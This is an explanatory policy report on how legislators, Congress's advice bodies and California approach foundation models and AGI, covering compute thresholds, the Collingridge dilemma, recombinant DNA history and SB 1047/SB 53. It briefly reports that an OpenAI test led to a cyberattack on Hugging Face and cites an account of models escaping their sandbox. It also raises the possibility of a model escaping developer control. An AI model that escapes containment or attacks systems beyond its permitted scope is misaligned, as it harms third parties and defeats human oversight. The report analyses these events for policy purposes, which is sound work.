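# Legislative responses to foundation models and AGI: science and technology policy in a critical period

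## What legislators are deciding, and why timing matters

Legislation on foundation models includes statutes and proposals to govern, promote or restrict general-purpose artificial intelligence, the technology behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Legislators can require developers to publish how they manage risk, send in auditors, or ban some models. They can also fund research and computing to get more AI sooner. In the United States, Congress has to decide whether states may keep writing their own rules, and every government has to decide how its own agencies may use the technology.

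Timing complicates all of these decisions. New models arrive every few months, while a statute often takes a year or more to pass and may then stand for decades. Some legislators want to act before the technology becomes entrenched, and others want to see its effects first.

### Foundation models, frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report, introduced the term *foundation model* for AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which performed passably on many tasks it had not been trained for.

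This is hard to turn into a legal definition because "broad" has no natural cutoff. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, but called for more work on the definition. Under that test, a large collection of web text would qualify, but a set of weather records would not. California's 2025 statute on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), uses only three short conditions: a broad data set, a design for general output, and adaptability to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

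A *frontier model* is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Because that standard changes as models improve, many statutes use a measurable proxy, the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold.

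*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. More exact definitions are disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and scores them from 0 to 100 percent. The systems of 2025 fell short because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, this standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and theirs were uneven. The same paper cautions that a test long used on humans may not measure the same thing in a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either. The field changes quickly, so the 2025 scores are no guide to the models of December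 2026.

Congress has put AGI into law without defining it. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to prepare for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but its list of definitions omits the term (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

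*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Drafters do not always distinguish it from AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or tasks, which is nearly the defense bill's definition of AGI. A ban on systems that match human performance could take effect years earlier than a ban on systems that far exceed it.

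### Why a general-purpose model fits badly into older law

Most product regulation starts from a known use. A regulator can state what a medical device or a credit-scoring program is for, test whether it does that job safely, and hold the maker responsible if it does not.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this depends on the system having one task. An evaluator can check a tenant-screening tool against past cases with known outcomes, and the worries about it (unfair treatment, decisions that nobody can explain) also apply to tools for hiring or lending. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it also writes children's stories, drafts legal documents and produces computer code, each with its own dangers, so there is no single task to test it on. Several companies may also stand between the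 developer and the person who suffers the harm. One of the paper's examples is New Mexico's HB 60, which covers AI that generates content yet requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a scoring tool with a fixed list of inputs, but it is hard to say what compliance would look like for a model that learned from enormous quantities of text.

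Wang and colleagues conclude that legislators should regulate uses and their effects, and rely only sparingly on technical properties such as computation. This is persuasive for harms that arise from using a model, but weaker for dangers that come with the model itself. A thief can copy a model's parameters before its release, and a model could escape its developer's control while still in internal use. Rules about specific uses, such as tenant screening, would not cover either event, and recent legislation on frontier models is largely about events of this kind.

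### Counting the computation

Since so many laws turn on a compute threshold, it helps to see where the number comes from. Language models learn from text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice that cost, or four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

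training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the parameter count in the formula is the number in use.

The example, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, is above California's threshold of 10^26 and well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 (compared in DLA Piper, 2025). Halving the training text would reduce the total to 6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but still six times the EU's. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the developer of this smaller model would cross California's threshold after just over 4 × 10^25 further operations.

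Such a threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the training computation before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Its weakness is that better methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation. The training total also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to work on a question, although the World Internet Conference report attributes much of the recent progress to this and to further training after the main run.

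### Critical junctures

A *critical juncture* is a short period in which choices have unusually large and lasting effects on later institutions. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it more precisely as a period in which people's choices are much more likely to shape the result than they were before or will be afterward. The period must be short relative to how long its effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but not for something that happens the next year.

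Afterward, path dependence sets in, meaning that past decisions narrow later ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how this works in technology. People coordinate around a choice, invest in it and build routines on it until it becomes too hard to reverse, whether or not it was the best choice available.

Capoccia and Kelemen insist on specifying which institution a critical juncture applies to, because a juncture for one may be an ordinary period for another. The late 2020s, for example, might settle how Congress and the states divide power over AI but leave the party system largely unchanged. Capoccia and Kelemen also hold that a juncture need not end in change. If Congress seriously considered licensing frontier models and then declined, it would still have passed through a critical juncture.

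Capoccia and Kelemen's account gives more weight to powerful people than to accident. They point out that Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794 and that Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe, whereas economists like to explain which side of the road people drive on as the result of many small chance events.

Legislators can only guess whether they now face a critical juncture over AI, because identifying one requires comparing their choices with later ones. The concept could also be the wrong one for AI. If the outcome depends mostly on a cause that builds up steadily, such as the falling cost of computing, there may be a tipping point at which everything seems to change at once, but no moment at which a vote would have mattered much more than usual.

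### The Collingridge dilemma

If early choices do matter most, legislators have to make them when they know least. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Legal scholars also speak of a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

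People who want early legislation stress the second half of the dilemma, that once a technology is widely used, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping it as it is. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates, because the intervention may no longer work. It gives the example of a flaw in a widely used stock-trading program, where a regulator who waits for full proof of harm may find that losses have already spread from firm to firm. On this view, ignorance is a reason to act sooner, at least where the harm could be large and fast.

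The argument for waiting starts with the risk that legislators will regulate the wrong things. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that checks the dilemma against decades of experience, puts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities. Rules for such technologies tend to restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. When legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research, they defined the banned research so poorly that researchers easily worked around the rules. An early law can also become entrenched itself, once companies have built compliance departments around it and an agency has grown up to run it.

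The same article gives evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later, so control more or less caught up. Even though nobody could calculate all the ways an aircraft might fail, regulators also kept civil aviation very safe, because a limited number of competent operators managed the risk and everyone agreed that caution was needed.

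Neither precedent fits AI exactly. Catching up worked for air pollution because the damage mostly came on gradually, and the article makes that success conditional on there being no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. As in aviation, a few large developers do the frontier work, which makes early control feasible, but that advantage shrinks once anyone can download a model of similar ability. A good part of the disagreement over timing is therefore about the kind of harm to expect. Someone who expects AI's harms to be visible and repairable can reasonably wait for evidence, but not someone who expects a sudden catastrophe.

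Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that people cite it far more often than they read his remedies, which were to keep several options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, and proceed in small steps so that mistakes are found quickly and are easy to correct. In legislation, the nearest equivalents are sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it), fixed review dates, and requiring disclosure before requiring changes. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, describes California's approach as a way to build up evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. However, a yearly review is frequent for a government but slow compared with the pace of AI. Collingridge also warned that competition between companies or nations narrows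 the options that people are willing to consider, and both kinds of competition are strong in AI.

### How a statute works on a technology

Any statute that regulates foundation models or AGI has to settle who must obey it, what they must do, who checks that they comply, and what happens if they don't. The legislature also has to decide how much to leave to an agency.

Section 1535, the defense provision on AGI, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months, study possible paths to AGI, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. Congress left nearly all the substance of that policy to the committee. Congress's defense committees oversee the work and are due a report by January 31, 2027. The public will get the unclassified part. The section contains no penalty,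 so if Congress is unhappy with the result, it would have to rely on hearings and the budget. A sunset clause ends the arrangement on December 31, 2027.

Laws for private companies need stronger means of enforcement. California's statute puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and enforces them with civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, would rely on audits and emergency orders.

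How quickly a law can keep up with the technology depends largely on how much power the legislature delegates. A threshold written into a statute stays the same until the legislature votes to change it. California has a state department review its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition by rule, subject to approval by Congress, according to an unofficial summary by Congress Docket. Letting an agency change the threshold on its own would be faster than either approach, but less directly accountable to voters.

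### Laws, bills, drafts and orders

News reports often fail to distinguish between documents with very different legal force. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's statute (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which imposed duties on companies from January 1, 2026. On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate, and it went to the commerce committee. That bill had no legal force when it was introduced. To become law, a bill has to pass both chambers in identical form and then win the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and it lapses if the two-year Congress ends first.

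A *discussion draft* comes even earlier in the process. A member or committee circulates it for comment before introducing it, and its sponsors can rewrite or drop it.

An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can take effect at once, but it has to rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already grants, and a later president can withdraw it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI used the threshold of 10^26 operations. His successor rescinded the order, but California's statute uses the same threshold. Congress sometimes writes an order's policy into law. Biden restricted American investment in sensitive Chinese technology by executive order in 2023, and Congress gave the restrictions a clear statutory basis in the defense act of December 2025. Kraus observes that most federal AI legislation passed since late 2022 has been part of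 the annual defense bill.

In December 2026, frontier models plan and carry out long tasks using software tools with little human help, and they match or exceed people on some tests. But no US federal statute governs the most capable models, though California and several foreign governments have legislated. The World Internet Conference report found that, as of August 31, 2026, fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Control of Congress is about to change, and any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

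## Scientific advice to Congress: from gene splicing to AI

Few members of Congress have scientific training, so they have to rely on others for expertise on new technologies. Congress has tried getting it from the scientists doing the work, from an office of its own, from agencies that answer to the president, and from the companies it might regulate. The episode that people most often compare with AI began in 1973, when biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another.

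### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1978

That year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed they could cut out a gene, join it to a small ring of bacterial DNA and get bacteria to copy the result. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory. In June 1973, participants at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

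The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off his own experiment with a tumor virus. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers could not enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

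In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments would stay off limits. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Critics have complained ever since that the scientists set the terms of the debate among themselves.

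The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks, and three levels of biological containment for the host organisms. They prohibited six classes of experiment, including work with the most dangerous pathogens and any deliberate release into the environment. Every institution doing the research had to have a biosafety committee. The penalty for breaking the rules was the loss of grants. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost part of his funding after he tried recombinant DNA on patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

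But a company that paid for its own research could legally ignore the guidelines. Boyer had co-founded one such company, Genentech, a few months before the guidelines came out. Some local governments did not want to rely on NIH. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments in the summer of 1976 and appointed a board of residents to study them. In early 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules, with some additions, to everyone in the city.

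Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, mostly to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. A federal interagency committee had recommended such a law that March. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave it with the federal health department. They also differed on whether cities and states could set stricter rules, a question that has arisen again with AI.

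None of the bills passed before the Congress ended. Scientific societies lobbied hard against them because they feared a statute would lock in precautions they had proposed when they knew very little. The evidence was also changing. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak for researchers to accidentally turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and House committee chairs could not agree on a version.

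NIH loosened the guidelines soon afterward. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the containment levels for many others. With the revision, NIH also gave members of the public more seats on its advisory committee. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Many companies voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH, partly to reassure investors and neighbors.

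People who oppose early AI legislation can reasonably cite this history. An agency wrote strict rules quickly, learned from experience and relaxed them without needing a vote, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. A 1977 statute might have kept the 1976 precautions in force for years. However, this approach worked largely because the danger turned out to be small. If the Falmouth experts had concluded that the danger was serious, the government would have had no general power to regulate private laboratories, just as companies were starting to build them.

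### Where the comparison with AI fails

NIH could govern gene splicing through its grants because it paid for most of the work. Private companies pay to train frontier models, at costs no research agency could match, so the government has no grants to withdraw. A federal body that wants the same influence over AI today needs either a statute or the developers' consent.

Competition is the other large difference. The biologists of 1974 competed for discoveries and prizes, and a delay of some months did them little harm. AI developers compete for customers and investment, and their governments compete with one another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many well-known researchers signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause.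 Some companies have since moved closer to the idea. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company that supports such standards could still decline to slow down unless its competitors do too.

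Safety evidence is also harder to accumulate for AI than it was for gene splicing. *E. coli* was the same organism in 1979 as in 1974, so earlier reassuring results still held as new ones came in, whereas a finding that this year's AI models cannot do something dangerous may not hold for next year's. Regulators of AI therefore cannot count on being able to relax their rules steadily, as NIH did, and they need some way to keep testing.

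### The Office of Technology Assessment

While NIH was working on its guidelines, Congress was setting up its own expert office. In the 1960s legislators had grown tired of relying on agencies' own claims to judge the expensive programs those agencies wanted, such as a supersonic airliner. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which began work in 1974.

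The governance of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was meant to keep either party from controlling it. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose the director and approved each major study. Committee chairs could request studies, and usually did so with the support of the committee's senior member from the other party. A council of outside experts and citizens advised the board. In its last years OTA had about 140 permanent staff, many of them scientists and engineers, and a budget of about $22 million a year, roughly one percent of what Congress spent on itself.

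A typical OTA assessment took one to two years. A small staff team ran it, with outside contractors and an advisory panel that included companies, academics and public-interest groups likely to disagree. The panel criticized drafts but did not have to approve the result. The published report explained the technology and set out several policy options with the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. Over its life OTA published about 750 reports and papers. A 1981 assessment of applied genetics gave Congress its own account of a field it had tried to regulate four years earlier. Members cited a 1983 review of polygraph tests when they restricted employers' use of lie detectors in 1988.

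Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Republicans had just won both chambers and promised to cut Congress's own budget first. OTA was an easy target because it was small and few voters supported it. Critics said it duplicated other bodies' work and often published its reports after the relevant votes. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left, and remembered its skeptical studies of President Reagan's missile defense plan. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former chief executive of the glass company Corning, led an effort to save it, which failed in the final negotiations.

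The complaint about speed was fair, and it would matter more for AI. A report on frontier models that took two years to write would describe systems that nobody used any more. But much of what legislators need to know about AI changes slowly. A report on how audits work, what a compute threshold can and cannot measure, or who is liable when an agent causes harm could stay useful for several years.

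### What Congress uses instead

Three bodies now share the work of advising Congress on science and technology. One of them, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programs for Congress and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team writes full technology assessments, including several on AI, and two-page briefings that members can read before a hearing. GAO has about 3,500 staff, most of them auditors and analysts who check how federal agencies spend money. Its strongest legal powers are over those agencies, so it can find out how the Pentagon buys AI much more easily than how a private company tests it.

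The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, has about 600 staff. It answers members' questions in confidence, often within days, and publishes neutral reports on pending issues. It mostly summarizes existing findings rather than doing original technical work. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution, convenes volunteer experts for studies that Congress or an agency commissions. These studies have great authority, but each needs a contract and often takes more than a year.

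In 2018 Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a separate nonprofit, whether this arrangement left a gap. The academy's reviewers found in 2019 that it did, and advised Congress to strengthen GAO and the Research Service and create a small office to coordinate science advice, but not to revive OTA. House appropriators approved $6 million that year to restart OTA, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the money.

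Demand for something like OTA has persisted. After one closed-door meeting on AI, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Kiowa County Press about a suggestion that experts from national laboratories and universities form a body to advise individual committees. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, have proposed a commission on the ethics of AI, which, according to News From The States, would inform both Congress and the public. A temporary commission can produce a good report, but its staff disperse afterward. California commissioned an expert report before it legislated on frontier models, and the European Union has attached a permanent scientific panel to its regulator.

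### The executive branch: OSTP, NIST and CAISI

Most of the federal government's AI expertise is in agencies that answer to the president. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president, coordinates research across agencies and drafts national strategies. It does not regulate companies or test models. Its appropriation is less than $10 million a year, and it borrows many of its staff from other agencies. Its director, Michael Kratsios, appeared before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 to discuss the administration's AI Action Plan. Republicans at the hearing largely supported the plan, Roll Call (2025) reported. The government published a transcript of the public hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Senators could question Kratsios, but he was there to defend the plan, and they had no technical staff comparable in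 size to OSTP's to check his answers.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards. It has roughly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $1 billion, most of which goes to subjects other than AI. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* gives organizations a common, voluntary method for finding and reducing risks. NIST has little regulatory power, so companies tend to be franker with it.

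The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its emphasis toward national security and American competitiveness. Developers give CAISI access to models under voluntary agreements, and its staff measure what the models can do in fields such as hacking and biology. It has also tested Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's in 2025. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, while Britain started its equivalent body in 2023 with £100 million.

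CAISI has a weak legal basis as well as a small budget. The executive branch created it, and a later administration could reorganize or close it as easily as this one renamed it. In early 2026 four senators, two from each party, reintroduced a bill to authorize its work in statute, according to the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that one of the four, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in October with principles that include federal testing.

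The weakness of relying on the executive became clear in the summer of 2026. Executive Order 14409 had set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their release. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what standards it was using, after what they considered haphazard responses to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their letter shows that even the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee lacked basic information about the reviews. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the details, LaCasse reports, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Government experts may have learned a good deal about the models by then, but Congress had no regular way to get that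 information from them.

### The closed forums of 2023

Congress's most ambitious attempt to learn about AI relied on none of these bodies. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine "AI Insight Forums" with two Republican colleagues, Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. Technology executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates answered senators' questions. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates took part in the first session, in September, and more than 60 senators came. The public and the press could not attend.

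Schumer argued that senators would learn more behind closed doors. At a public hearing each member gets a few minutes, and many use them to make a speech for the cameras. A senator who doesn't understand how a model learns is also more likely to admit it in private. The four organizers, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gave another reason for working outside the usual system. They wrote in their 2024 report that AI does not fall neatly within the jurisdiction of any single committee, and that they wanted to complement the committees' work.

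Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had objected in writing before the forums began. They asked Schumer to open the meetings, publish the briefing materials and hear from people whom badly designed AI systems had harmed. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) repeats the complaint three years later, arguing that executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check their claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. The best account of who took part came from Tech Policy Press, an online publication.

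The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, best known for recommending $32 billion in emergency spending on AI (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*). Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the roadmap had little on safeguards and mentioned data centers once. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, while Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them.

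That last claim is hard to prove. Congress has held many open hearings on AI and data privacy without passing comprehensive laws on either, so openness alone probably would not have saved those bills. The complaint about the record is stronger. When OTA published a report, anyone could check its reasoning and use it years later. Senators who attended the forums may have learned a great deal, but new senators and the staff of other committees cannot look up what the executives said. The closed format has lasted. LaCasse reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers.

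### The committee proposals of autumn 2026

Two events made many members feel that Congress needed something more permanent. In July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that the industry was rushing to build systems that improve themselves. Within weeks Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the leaders of both parties for a select committee on AI, starting with the next Congress. The parties would share the committee's leadership, and it could issue subpoenas and would have to recommend legislation (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on September 29, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution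 to keep pace with the technology (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. The resolution that creates it determines whether it can write bills or only investigate and recommend. With subpoena power, it could make a company hand over internal test results, which OTA's analysts could rarely do in practice. Existing committees can also investigate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack in September as he prepared an inquiry in a subcommittee on disaster management. The fact that a disaster subcommittee took the lead on a failed AI test somewhat supports the argument that nobody in the Senate is clearly responsible for AI.

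After the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, the idea became part of a leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader, saying that "the Senate moves like a glacier" in the face of AI's risks. In a November 19 letter to both men, John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with AI while complementing other committees (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2026). He also hoped it would position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, an aim in tension with the shared leadership Gallego wanted. Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

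*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's answer to Hickenlooper. He proposed a bipartisan joint committee of senators and House members that would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees kept their oversight of the industry. He also wanted to bring back OTA, independent of the executive branch. A committee can bargain and compel testimony, and a professional staff can tell its members whether the testimony makes technical sense.

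Congress has used a powerful joint committee to oversee a dangerous technology before. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946, could write legislation for both chambers and built up expertise. But over time its members became champions of nuclear power, and critics said they protected the industry they were supposed to oversee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A joint committee on AI, with members who spend years working closely with a few developers, would run the same risk.

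In December 2025, House Democrats separately formed a party commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu of California and two other members (Route Fifty, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, 2025). Lieu told the Miami Herald that the commission would have a framework ready by the end of 2026. He and Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, also want a House select committee with subpoena power, and Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, is reportedly open to one. LaCasse says the most likely obstacle is Democrats on committees that already oversee AI. When the House created a select committee on climate change in 2019, senior Democrats with authority over energy resisted the idea, and the committee ended up without power to issue subpoenas or write bills.

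Schumer did not publicly adopt either plan during the campaign. His spokesperson told Giella that he had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda, so they could "hit the ground running" in January. This suggests he would rather work through the existing committees, whose chairs have the most to lose from a new committee.

On December 1, current and incoming Democratic senators reelected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*). The ballot was secret, and AI was only one of the issues. *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (MPR News, 2026) also reports frustration over the lack of chances for advancement and a wish for a more dynamic messenger. The leadership team Schumer announced two days later includes Warner and Sanders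 (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Both have pressed for more scrutiny of AI, though Sanders would go much further.

The vote settled who would lead, but not how the Senate would get its advice on AI. A resolution to create a select committee can be filibustered, and Democrats will hold fewer than the 60 seats needed to end a filibuster, so they would need some Republican support. A joint committee would also need the House's approval. Reviving OTA is legally the simplest option, because Congress never repealed the 1972 act. Congressional leaders would have to appoint a new board and fund the office in the annual legislative-branch spending bill, and the office would then need a year or more to hire people who understand frontier models.

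## California: from a vetoed bill to a transparency law

California passed its own law on frontier models, SB 53, without waiting for Congress. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, asked a group of academics what to do instead, and signed SB 53 a year later.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

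In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The cost threshold would have kept smaller companies exempt as computing got cheaper.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially help cause mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from something like a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The vetoed bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It included a plan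 for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the audits, the 72-hour deadline and the shutdown capability among the provisions missing from SB 53.

The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the penalty for a first violation could reach $100 million. After amendments in August 2024, these penalties applied mainly to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

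Supporters, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pointed out that leading developers had already promised governments they would test for catastrophic dangers. The bill would have held them to that promise. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

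Some critics were concerned specifically about models that anyone can download. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the requirement to copies the developer still controlled. But a developer also had to take reasonable care over what others might do with a modified copy, and its lawyers might well have advised against releasing the model openly at all.

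Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his request for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about where the technology was heading.

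His first objection is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so it is no better at covering small but dangerous models. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

### The expert report of June 2025

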